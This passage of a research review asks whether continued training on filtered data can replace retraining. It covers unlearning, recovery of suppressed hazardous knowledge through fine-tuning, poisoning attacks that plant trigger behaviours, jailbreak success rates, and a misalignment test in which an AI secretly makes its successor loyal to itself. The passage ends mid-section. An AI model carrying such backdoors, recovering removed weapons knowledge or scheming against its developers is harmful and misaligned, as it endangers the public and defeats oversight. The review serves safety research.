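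The separation is never as clean in a deep network as in the example. A linear model's features are fixed, but a deep network computes its own in its early layers. Training on retained text alters those layers, which changes what the later layers receive when the model processes a removed document. Predictions on F can therefore shift in either direction, even without any direct conflict. A language model's error on its training text also never reaches zero, so every batch moves the weights a little.

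Real filters also miss some of the unwanted material. A model retrained from scratch learns from what remains too, but in continued training these leftovers help the model retain what it already knows about the subject. Experiments are needed to show how these effects balance out.

### Continued training on non-toxic text

The earliest large tests looked at toxic language, meaning insults and other abuse. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected about 100,000 sentence openings from web text and had language models complete each one 25 times. They scored the completions with Perspective API, an automated classifier. The main measure was the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 completions was toxic.

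In one study, researchers continued pretraining GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on about 150,000 documents with low toxicity scores. For comparison, they did the same with toxic documents. This was plain continued training, with no unlearning term in the loss.

| Model | No opening given | Non-toxic openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| After non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
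| After toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |

Further training on filtered data greatly reduces toxic output when the model writes unprompted, but much less when the prompt is already abusive. Gehman and colleagues asked whether further training can ever make a language model fully forget toxic pretraining data. They suggested that GPT-2 might have memorised some of it, or that toxic examples might affect the model more strongly and be harder to unlearn.

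The experiment can't settle that question because it had no retrained model for comparison. A model trained only on clean text would still have learned to continue a passage in its opening style, and might complete some abusive openings abusively. The share of openings it completed this way would correspond to the 0.6 in the linear example, and nobody knows how much of the remaining 59% it accounts for.

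The training data were also much cleaner than a filtered dataset would be. The same classifier rated 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's original training set as toxic, so a filter that removed them would leave more than 95%. The standard version of this method keeps only the least toxic 2%, according to *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2022). Training on such unusually clean text teaches the model a politer style, which probably suppresses abuse more than training on ordinary filtered data would.

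Wang and colleagues repeated this approach on models of 126 million to 530 billion parameters, continuing to train them on non-toxic documents because filtering the corpus and retraining several times would have cost too much. Before this training, the models were about equally toxic at every size, which suggests that toxicity depends more on the training data than on the number of parameters. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the further training lowered the share of openings with a toxic completion from 59% to 43%. Among toxic openings, the share fell from 90% to 79%.

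The source of the clean text mattered a good deal. Training on a human-labelled collection of non-toxic text raised the overall share slightly, to 61%. The less toxic half of the text that the model had generated itself worked best. It lowered the share to 38% with only a third as many documents, although the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The human-labelled collection's failure to help suggests that the absence of abuse was not all that mattered.

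Larger models were harder to change. Training on self-generated text cut toxic output by 37% in a model with about 8 billion parameters but by only 27% in one with 530 billion. Results from small models may therefore not carry over to larger ones.

Other experiments also found a partial reduction. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) reports that continued training on non-toxic text cut the probability of toxic sentences by 27% in the best model, from a starting level of nearly 40%. *UniDetox* (2025) reports that GPT-2 XL also became less toxic after training on text sampled from itself, so some of the benefit may come from a general shift in the model's style. The model may still be able to write toxic text, even if it does so less often.

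### Forgetting individual examples

*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar et al., 2022) came closer to the comparison a developer needs because it included control models that never trained on the removed examples. The researchers trained one model on a dataset and another on the same dataset plus some extra examples, then continued training both on the original dataset alone. At intervals, they ran a membership inference attack, a test that uses a model's outputs to estimate whether it had trained on the extra examples.

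Models tend to have a lower loss on examples they have trained on, and the test uses this difference. Some examples are easy for any model, so the researchers adjusted the loss threshold for each one. For the image experiments, they used the outputs of a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the extra examples, which an outsider would rarely have.

In the main image experiment, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for 90 passes of about 5,000 steps each. After 50 passes, the researchers inserted one batch of extra examples ten times. The test's precision (the share of its positive guesses that were right) stayed very high for many passes and took ten passes to fall to about 65%, compared with 50% for random guessing. By the guessing-game standard of Triantafillou and colleagues, a 65% success rate corresponds to an ε of about 0.6.

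It took ten passes, or about 50,000 steps, to weaken the traces of a single batch. That is a ninth of the full training run. The network was also only partway through training. If its learning rate was still well above the minimum then, a finished model that resumes training at a low rate would probably forget more slowly.

The team also tested a speech-recognition model and a language model with 110 million parameters. For these they inserted made-up sequences called canaries and measured exposure:

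exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the true one)

The rank comes from sorting all the possible canaries by the model's loss. If there are about a million possibilities, exposure is 20 when the true canary has the lowest loss and 1 when it falls in the middle of the list. The speech model trained on some canaries 20 times. After the researchers removed them from the training data, exposure fell considerably within 10,000 steps and kept falling. The language model's canaries were strings of random tokens that appeared between 1 and 100 times, and the model forgot them to some degree however often they had appeared.

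But forgetting is not guaranteed. Jagielski and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, k-means, which sorts data points into groups, can retain the influence of an early example forever. They also found that models trained deterministically, without the usual randomness, did not forget. They proved that the randomness of training causes forgetting in one simple task, estimating an average. They cite earlier work that found continued training too slow to replace unlearning, though only on small datasets.

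These experiments measure whether someone can detect a particular example, not whether the model knows what the example contains. Random strings are the clearest case of the 0.4 in the linear example, because nothing in the retained data supports them. A fact about a pathogen, however, may appear in dozens of removed documents while thousands of retained ones support it. A model could then lose every detectable trace of the removed documents' wording and still answer questions about the fact.

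### Planted behaviours

Security researchers have also studied whether learned behaviour persists, because of poisoning attacks. In these attacks, someone slips documents into the training data to teach the model a hidden behaviour, such as switching to another language whenever a certain phrase appears. A developer who discovers the documents can remove them and continue training on clean data, which is the same procedure as updating a model after filtering.

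*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes a test in which training on clean data lasted several times as long as the earlier training on poisoned data. The planted behaviour weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread through the training batches, even though every version of the attack had succeeded almost perfectly just before the clean training began.

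Two models that behave alike when the filter changes can thus forget at different speeds, so a developer can't tell from the old model's behaviour alone how much clean training it needs. A planted behaviour may also be more or less durable than knowledge of a subject, since clean text rarely contains the trigger phrase and so gives the model little chance to unlearn its response.

### Why suppressed knowledge comes back

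Leaving data out of further training removes knowledge slowly, so many developers would prefer to add an explicit unlearning objective. The best-known is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the removed data so that the model predicts that data less accurately. Knowledge suppressed this way can return during later training, even when the new data contain none of it.

The linear model illustrates one way this can happen. Suppose the developer somehow knows that a retrained model would output 0.6 on the removed input, and trains the old model on that input with 0.6 as the target. The weights move along (0.6, 0.8), from (1, 0.5) to (0.76, 0.18). The output on the removed input is now correct, but the output on the retained input has dropped to 0.76. Ordinary training on the retained input then returns the first weight to 1, leaving the weights at (1, 0.18). This raises the output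 on the removed input from 0.6 to 0.744, so training on harmless data has reversed more than a third of the developer's 0.4 reduction.

Training towards both targets at once would have avoided this and reached (1, 0), the retrained model. That is a reason to combine unlearning with continued training on retained data, as most methods do. But this would have worked so well only because the developer knew the figure of 0.6, which developers usually find by retraining.

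Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, studied the effect in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They trained the model on the full benchmark, then used gradient ascent and two other explicit methods to try to make it unlearn ten authors and keep the other 190. They then tested whether the model could still give the ten authors' full names.

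Researchers compared two kinds of harmless further training. One used other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. The other used questions worded the same way as the forgotten ones but about different authors, all from the retained set. Training on the similarly worded questions restored the forgotten names far more effectively. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few steps of this training recovered some of the names, while training on other questions about the forgotten authors recovered none.

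The researchers' explanation is that unlearning had suppressed the wrong part of the answer. Each answer consisted of a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by a name. Because the phrase recurred across answers, unlearning suppressed it more than the names. Training on similar questions restored the phrase, and the names came back with it. When the researchers first had another language model reword the forgotten questions in many ways, the suppression spread more evenly. After 50 unlearning steps on the reworded questions, training on similar questions no longer brought the names back.

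The questions that restored the names were retained data, so a developer who unlearns F and then continues ordinary training on R may undo part of the unlearning. Subject matter is also a poor guide to which data are risky. In a separate test about the Harry Potter books, Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that meaningless filler text restored forgotten answers about as well as text about the characters did.

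In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of a forgotten answer by multiplying the neuron's activity by the effect of a small change in that activity. After unlearning, the neurons that supported the answer had lost relatively little of their influence, while other neurons had begun to lower its probability. The knowledge was still in the weights, and later training could weaken this suppression.

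In tests on two models with 3 billion parameters, six existing unlearning methods reduced accuracy on a set of facts about celebrities to 0%. Fine-tuning the models on a tenth of those facts raised accuracy on the rest to between 18% and 68%, depending on the model and method. Fine-tuning them instead on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of requests and answers, raised it to between 14% and 64%.

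The Alpaca figures are weaker evidence than they look. The paper's stopping rule implies that random guessing would score about 33%, and eleven of the twelve results were below, at or just above that level. A model that had lost the facts could rise from 0% to 33% by starting to guess again. Only one result, 64% for gradient ascent on one of the models, is clearly above chance. The experiment with a tenth of the facts is more convincing, since six of its twelve results were above 45%, but it lacks a comparison with a retrained model given the same examples.

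### Keeping only a narrow retained set

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, specified what a model should keep, such as the ability to answer medical questions, and tried to make it forget everything else, so that they would not have to list dangerous material. Their experiments also included plain continued training on the retained examples, so they show what the explicit forgetting objective added beyond that training.

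They started from four small models that had already been through safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The retained set was 40,000 medical requests and answers. In the plain version, the models simply trained on those. In the full version, each model also generated text of its own, and training pushed its predictions on that text towards a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. The full objective is

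L = λL_forget + (1 − λ)L_retain

where L_forget is lowest when the predictions on self-generated text are uniform, and L_retain is the ordinary loss on the medical examples. When the model's output on a request came close to uniform, the system replaced the resulting gibberish with a fixed refusal.

The researchers then asked the models 100 harmful questions, both directly and disguised with 20 known tricks for getting past refusals. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced a harmful answer, first for direct questions and then for disguised ones.

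| Model | Original | Medical examples only | With the forgetting objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 7.0 / 52.5 | 16.0 / 48.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 2.0 / 18.1 | 9.0 / 60.3 | 0.0 / 0.1 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 1.0 / 14.2 | 11.0 / 39.2 | 1.0 / 0.0 |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.0 / 29.2 | 6.0 / 45.9 | 0.0 / 0.3 |

Plain training on harmless medical text made the models more dangerous in seven of the eight comparisons. When the retained set was mathematics, the smallest model's rate of harmful answers to direct questions rose from 7% to 61%. Neither retained set was a collection of harmful answers, so the most likely explanation is that the new training weakened the models' tendency to refuse without removing their ability to answer.

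With the forgetting objective, the rates fell almost to zero, but performance outside medicine suffered badly. The largest model's score on a set of school mathematics problems dropped from 71% to under 1%. A developer with a single narrow use might accept that loss, but it makes the method unsuitable for a general assistant.

The suppression did not last either. When Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned one of these models on 400 Alpaca examples, attack success rose to about 40%, within the range of the original models on disguised questions. Such a small set of everyday requests and answers could hardly have taught the model how to do harm, so the knowledge must have been in its weights already. The researchers concluded that their method suppresses harmful abilities without fully erasing them. By comparison, O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens to try to teach their filtered models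 the missing biology.

Sasaki and colleagues also trained a one-billion-parameter model from random weights on the same 40,000 examples. The medical version produced strings of repeated words and commas, and the mathematical version mostly repeated numbers. A real filtered dataset contains hundreds of billions of tokens, so this experiment doesn't test retraining as a developer would do it. But it does show that the updated models' command of language came almost entirely from the old weights rather than from the retained examples. The harmful knowledge came from the old weights too. Some researchers therefore try to transfer the wanted abilities to a new model by distillation, which trains it on the old model's outputs.

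## What does filtering from the start of training achieve?

A model trained from scratch on filtered data lacks most of the knowledge that the filter targets. Teaching it that knowledge afterwards takes more training than restoring suppressed knowledge in a model trained on unfiltered data. Three teams published evidence for this in 2025 and 2026, and a model fine-tuned on filtered data would have to match their retrained models. None of them continued training a finished, unfiltered model on the filtered data, although one team switched its filter on partway through training, which is fairly similar.

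### The filter and the tests in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues drew their blocklist from the scientific papers behind WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about biology with possible weapons uses. They had a language model search 15,231 of these papers for technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text, then check each term for relevance to biological risk. The final list still includes "immune complexes" and "antimicrobial surfaces", which helps explain why more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

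The classifier that rechecked flagged documents was trained on 198,184 labelled examples. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same facts might appear on the web in a lecture transcript or an exam. So the researchers had a language model rewrite papers in those forms, and added about 75,000 web documents labelled by another model. They set the classifier to remove any document whose estimated probability of being on the unwanted topic was about 1% or higher. With a 50% threshold, the filter would have removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

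Because the filter and the test questions come from the same papers, the test probably overstates how well the filter works. Someone trying to build a weapon might need knowledge that neither the filter nor the test covers.

A model can also score 46% on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology, by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions. For the multiple-choice version, they removed the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The cloze version has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options together. Instead, the software measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, corrects for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice.

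### What the filtered models knew

Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens of annealing data with a larger share of scientific and instructional text. The table gives percentage scores for each combination of filters. The last column averages the scores on MMLU, HellaSwag, one test of physical common sense and one of reading comprehension.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | Average proxy knowledge | General ability |
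|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 39.66 | 56.05 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37 | 24.44 | 29.90 | 55.53 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 33.99 | 26.77 | 30.38 | 57.88 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.25 | 25.74 | 30.50 | 57.37 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.75 | 25.19 | 30.97 | 56.22 |

On the cloze test, all four filtered models scored within two points of 25%, the score expected from guessing. On multiple choice, three of them kept more than half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing, and the fourth kept half. Ordinary biology in the retained data may help a model rule out wrong options, and some shortcuts may have remained in the test after it was cleaned. An updated model that fell to 25% on multiple choice would therefore score below the filtered models and overshoot the target.

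The differences among the filtered models are too small to interpret, because with this number of questions, the random choice of questions can move the average by about a point. The ranking also doesn't follow the strictness of the filters, since the highest of the four scores belongs to a model with the stricter filter in annealing. The drop of about nine points from the unfiltered model is far too large to be explained by the choice of questions.

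The two models that used only the blocklist in annealing scored about 1.7 points below the unfiltered model on MMLU, a small loss that is not visible in the general averages. That is roughly the largest difference chance should produce, judging by the seed experiment of Madaan and colleagues. Some of that loss would be unsurprising, because MMLU includes virology. The model with the best general average, 57.88%, beat the unfiltered model almost entirely because of its score on the reading test.

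The grid has no model with unfiltered pretraining and filtered annealing, and the revised version of the paper doesn't add one. A developer would get that combination by keeping the old pretrained weights and changing only the later data. Comparing such a model with the four filtered models would show directly how much of the benefit of retraining can be had by changing the data late in training.

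### How long the ignorance lasts

To test whether the knowledge was absent or only suppressed, O'Brien and colleagues measured tamper resistance, the amount of further training a model withstands before a removed capability appears. For comparison, they applied Circuit Breaking to the unfiltered model, because earlier tests had ranked it the most tamper-resistant method for altering a finished model. Circuit Breaking trains a small set of extra weights so that harmful text no longer produces its usual internal activity, while harmless text still does. In a second version, they also trained the model to withstand deliberate disturbances of that activity.

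Before any tampering, Circuit Breaking looked about as good as retraining. It gave slightly lower scores on multiple-choice questions and slightly higher scores on cloze questions, and its effects on general ability were similarly small. A developer who looked only at these scores would have no reason to pay for a new training run.

When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further, for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the missing biology, the filtered models resisted learning it best. According to their survey of earlier work, other safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps or fewer, and they estimated the improvement at more than tenfold. The filtered models came second in only one kind of test, which used multiple-choice questions and manipulated the models' internal activity instead of their weights.

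The result with harmless text is more informative for a developer choosing between an update and a new run. Training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid Circuit Breaking but didn't change what the filtered models knew about the dangerous topics. *Deep Ignorance* also includes a retrained model, which the relearning experiments of Yang and colleagues and of Sasaki and colleagues lacked, and so shows what harmless training does when a model has no dangerous knowledge to revive.

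The resistance has limits. The attack was very short compared with the models' original training, and a filtered model can presumably learn the subject like any other if it trains on enough of the right text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that their attacks give only a lower bound on what a more capable attacker could recover. Their models also had modest abilities. They had no instruction tuning, and the team trained them just long enough for the unfiltered model to pass 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test, not far above the score for always picking the longest answer.

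### Facts supplied in the prompt

Filtering keeps facts out of a model's weights, but the model can still use those facts when they appear in its input. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and posed each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Reading and applying a technical passage is a general skill that a model can learn from the retained data.

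Circuit Breaking impaired the use of dangerous passages as well as the recall of dangerous facts, which matters for any model with a search tool. Applying it to a filtered model gave the best protection across all the attacks. No model withstood further training on the dangerous biology combined with an abstract in the prompt.

A filtered model's ability to use supplied facts can be an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology and withhold it from everyone else. Both groups would use the same filtered model.

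They also tried teaching filtered models false biology, rather than only withholding the real facts. They had a language model rewrite the dangerous papers to include errors, subtle in one version and glaring in the other, and mixed the results into the annealing data. The models became slightly slower to learn the real facts during an attack, but their scores on the proxy tests often rose. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the questions. Changing the data late in training can therefore move a test score in an unexpected direction.

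### Anthropic's 33% reduction

The AI company Anthropic ran a similar comparison on its own models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch. One model in each pair was trained on unfiltered data and the other on data without documents that a classifier had marked as harmful. The filter covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers kept the two datasets the same size by drawing the filtered one from a larger pool, whereas O'Brien and colleagues repeated documents.

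Accuracy on harmful WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% that guessing would give:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model's margin over guessing was about 33% smaller than the unfiltered model's. As a share of raw accuracy, the same drop is under 9%. Subtracting the guessing rate is fairer, but it leaves a small margin that is sensitive to error. If both accuracies were off by 0.4 points in opposite directions, the reduction could be from 25% to 41%.

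The same formula gives reductions of 59% to 67% when applied to the averages in *Deep Ignorance*. This doesn't mean its filter is twice as good, because the two teams used different questions and training data, and Anthropic's test covered more kinds of weapon. Chen and colleagues could also have chosen a stricter threshold. They reported the 33% figure for a setting that caused no significant loss on the harmless tests, which included prose, code, mathematics, chemistry and biology.

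Chen and colleagues compared classifiers on a set of artificial documents, using a measure that penalises both missed documents and false alarms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions scored highest, at 0.96 out of 1, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Running the larger model over all the data would have cost too much, so it only checked documents the small one had flagged. Training on data from this two-step filter slightly increased the model's accuracy on harmful questions, which filtering is meant to lower. The small classifier worked better alone. Chen and colleagues suspect that the artificial documents differed too much from real training data. A classifier's test score therefore doesn't reliably predict what a model will learn from the filtered data, which makes choosing a filter expensive if every candidate needs its own training run.

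Chen and colleagues did not test how well the reduction lasts through further training, and they recommend that others do so. Their evidence therefore covers what a retrained model can answer, but not how hard it would be to teach it the filtered material.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Removing whole documents is crude, because a document often contains both dangerous and harmless material. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. Because their models (61 million to 1.8 billion parameters) were too small to show dangerous capabilities, they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in, while preserving related subjects such as biology.

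Medical text was widely scattered, and only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. A document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but about half of the tokens in those documents were not medical. A document filter therefore discards much useful text and still leaves many medical passages behind.

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering tokens. With loss masking, the model receives the medical tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never receives the original. For the same loss of medical ability, both methods reduced the model's ability in biology less than document filtering did.

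To measure the effect, they asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly on medical text:

slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered

Here the two values of C are the amounts of training computation that a filtered and an unfiltered model need to reach the same loss on medical articles. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal. The model with token removal predicted medical text about as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

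The slowdown increased with model size for every kind of filter. The reason is that extra computation improves a filtered model's medical predictions more slowly. Suppose the loss on medical text is aC^(−α) without a filter and bC^(−β) with one, where β is smaller than α. Setting the two losses equal gives

slowdown = (b/a)^(1/α) × C_filtered^(1 − β/α)

The exponent on C_filtered is positive, so the slowdown grows with computation. For example, if β were half of α, using a hundred times as much computation would make the slowdown ten times as large.

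The direction of this trend is better supported than the figure of 7,000. If training tokens rise in proportion to parameters, as they roughly do when developers try to make the best use of compute, the 61-million-parameter model used about 1/890 as much compute as the largest one. A 7,000-fold slowdown is then outside the range of the main experiments, so the estimate probably depends on extrapolating the unfiltered curve below its smallest model.

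Other tests also showed a large effect. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss outside biology and medicine. On free-response health questions, the token-filtered models were correct about ten times less often according to the paper's text, and up to twenty times less often according to one of its captions. One of these models attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying and social media.

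Label errors quickly weaken the method. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, the first few errors did the most harm. A developer can compensate by lowering the threshold to remove more text, but this also makes the model worse at everything else. Rathi and Radford also warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter misses, which could reverse the trend with size.

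### A smaller advantage in tamper resistance

Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on unwanted text. They trained each model on medical articles until it predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, to catch up, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the model with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the model with token removal needed 13 times as many.

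The figure for document filtering is much weaker than the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, though both concern the removal of whole documents. This may be because Rathi and Radford measured the training needed for full recovery, while O'Brien and colleagues tested how well models resisted a fixed amount of training. The RMU model's loss dropped steeply within a few steps, whereas the filtered models improved gradually, so a short attack would show a larger gap between them than a long one. Scattered medical passages in the retained documents may also have given the document-filtered model a head start.

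In these experiments, larger models were less resistant to tampering because they needed less further training to catch up, relative to their pretraining compute. This was true of both filtering and RMU, but resistance fell faster with RMU, so filtering's relative advantage grew. The growing slowdown still doesn't mean that a large filtered model is proportionally harder to retrain on the missing subject.

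### A filter that starts late

The most direct evidence about keeping old weights is in an appendix to the same paper, where Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million parameters and switched on loss masking at different points in the run. Waiting until 40% of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective. They describe filtering only near the end of training as "exponentially worse" than filtering throughout.

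In effect, these models had continued training on filtered data, under conditions that favored forgetting. When filtering started 40% of the way through the run, more than half the training remained and the learning rate was still well above its minimum. A developer updating a finished model would rarely have either advantage. However, loss masking leaves medical tokens in the input, which may help a model retain what it has learned, so filtering out whole documents might lead to somewhat more forgetting.

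The tenfold drop doesn't mean that the models forgot nothing. Suppose the decline really is exponential, with a factor of ten for every 40% of delay. A filter that never comes on must give a slowdown of 1, so the formula is

slowdown = 10^(r/0.4)

where r is the fraction of training that remains when the filter starts. Filtering throughout would give about 316, and a 40% delay about 32. A model that kept all the medicine from the first 40% of its training and learned no more would do as well as an unfiltered model with 40% of the computation, a slowdown of only 2.5. On these assumptions, the late-filtered model forgot a good part of its medicine, but it still ended up much closer to the unfiltered model than retraining would have brought it.

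Adding knowledge to a trained model is easier than removing it. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could release a filtered model to the public and train a copy on the removed material for trusted users, without a second run from scratch. They expect this to be reasonably cheap for the developer but still expensive for an attacker. If they are right, a developer who might want both versions should train the filtered one first.

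### Filling the gap in the grid

The model missing from *Deep Ignorance* would be filtered only for the last 50 billion of its 550 billion training tokens, so r is about 0.09 and the formula gives a slowdown of only 1.7. This estimate is rough because it applies a result from small models and medicine to a larger model and a different subject. It also treats all training text alike, though the annealing data contain more science than the earlier text. Still, it suggests that filtering only the annealing data would leave most of the dangerous knowledge in place.

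Running the experiment would settle the question and would take about 9% of the computation of a full training run. O'Brien and colleagues have published the unfiltered checkpoint from just before annealing, the annealing data and the code for their filters.

The new model could score lower than the unfiltered model without having forgotten anything. The unfiltered model's 39.66% includes whatever it learned from dangerous documents in the annealing data, which the new model would never train on. Also testing the checkpoint from before annealing would distinguish knowledge the model lost from knowledge it never gained.

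If the new model scored about 30%, the next test would be to train it further on Wikipedia articles. If its score on dangerous biology then rose, that would suggest the knowledge had only been suppressed. If the score stayed low, and the model also resisted training on the removed biology text for as long as the retrained models did, continued training on filtered data would have met the standard for absence of knowledge. That result would still apply only to a model taken before the last stage of training, when O'Brien and colleagues raise the learning rate again. A finished model has also been annealed on the unfiltered data, and its developer would have to undo the effects of that too.

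## If the aim is to change conduct, can the data be changed late?

A developer can change a model's conduct late in training, at a small fraction of the cost of a new run. In the most direct test so far, adding a billion tokens at the end of training, half of them examples of good behaviour, improved a model's choices more than retraining from scratch on filtered data did. The gain came from the added examples, and later fine-tuning removed part of it.

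### Preferences throughout pretraining

Early evidence favoured intervening from the start of pretraining. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens and compared several ways of using a classifier's judgements during pretraining. In the toxicity experiment, the classifier estimated the probability that each sentence of the training text was toxic. One method, filtering, dropped the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the rest to keep the token count the same.

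Conditional training, the method that worked best on toxicity, kept all the text. It placed one marker before each acceptable sentence and a different one before each of the rest, so the model learned what sort of text follows each marker. To get clean output, the researchers started each generation with the marker for acceptable text. Over 4,096 unprompted samples, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 for an ordinary model and 0.0011 for the conditional one, about 13 times lower.

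Korbak and colleagues then took checkpoints of the ordinary model after 50% and 90% of its training and used the classifier's judgements only for the remainder, keeping the total amount of training the same. Both resulting models were clearly more toxic than the one trained conditionally from the start, and the later switch did worse. In a parallel experiment on leaking personal details such as phone numbers, the scores were 0.0013 for conditional training throughout, 0.0018 for the switch at 50% and 0.0023 for the switch at 90%.

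These models are tiny by current standards, and their whole pretraining used fewer tokens than the instruction tuning of some later research models. A model that switches late also trains on fewer labelled sentences, so the design doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. Korbak and colleagues concluded that good behaviour depends closely on how much feedback a model receives. They didn't test whether concentrated feedback at the end of training could make up for a late start.

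### Good examples at three stages

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested such a dose on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They were concerned that web text contains many stories and essays about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and that a model asked to act as an AI assistant may imitate those systems. They trained models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, and varied the text about AI.

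The test of conduct has 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can either make it serve the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which a model chooses the bad action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt. Choosing at random would give 50%. A language model wrote the questions, basing 2,671 on articles, blog posts and podcasts and the other 1,503 on a textbook.

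The researchers also generated documents in which an AI faces a situation like one in the article questions and acts well, about 2,800 documents for each question. They wrote none for the textbook questions, which therefore test whether the effect spreads to new situations. Different models received the documents on three schedules:

- Throughout training, 5.5 billion tokens of these documents made up about 1% of the data.
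- In midtraining only, 500 million tokens were spread over the last 9% of training.
- In a final stage after midtraining, the same 500 million tokens were mixed with an equal amount of replayed midtraining data.

The paper calls the last schedule the final 1% of training, but one billion tokens out of 551 billion is about 0.2%. This schedule amounts to continued training of a finished base model (one not yet fine-tuned into an assistant). The learning rate rises back to its midtraining peak and then falls to zero.

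All models then went through the same post-training: instruction tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The table gives misalignment rates on the article questions, in per cent. The last column shows the rates with a system prompt, a standing instruction telling the model it is a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

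| Training data | Base model | After post-training | With the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 30.8 | 27.7 |
| Unfiltered, good examples throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Unfiltered, good examples in midtraining | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Unfiltered, good examples in final stage | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| Filtered, good examples throughout | 4.2 | 15.6 | 7.3 |
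| Filtered, good examples in midtraining | 2.3 | 20.4 | 12.6 |
| Filtered, good examples in final stage | 2.8 | 11.9 | 12.4 |

In the unfiltered base models, examples had a larger effect when they were added later in training. Adding them in the final stage cut the misalignment rate from 44.7% to 0.9%, with a tenth as many synthetic tokens as adding them throughout. Documents about AI systems behaving badly also had a larger effect when added later, raising the rate to 50.8% when spread throughout training, 67.2% when added in midtraining and 73.5% when added in the final stage.

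Post-training reversed the order. The rate rose from 0.9% to 15.2% for the model given the examples in midtraining, and from 9.2% to 13.2% for the model given them throughout. Tice and colleagues suspect that the safety examples in post-training caused the increase, because they concern users' harmful requests rather than an AI's own deception or pursuit of power. A developer who compared only the base models would have chosen midtraining and ended up with the higher rate.

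The remaining difference between 13.2% and 15.2% is small. The standard errors are 1.5 and 0.7 points, so the gap is only a little over one standard error, and it almost vanishes with the system prompt. On the textbook questions, the advantage of insertion throughout was slightly clearer, at 9.6% against 12.6% without a system prompt. The standard errors reflect only changes in the prompt. Tice and colleagues could do only one training run per condition, so they couldn't measure how much the rates vary between runs.

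The midtraining model's result is harder to explain, because it trained on the same 500 million tokens as the final-stage model but finished nine points worse. The good examples made up only 1% of midtraining but half of the final stage, so concentration may matter as much as timing. Tice and colleagues offer no firm explanation.

### Filtering against adding examples

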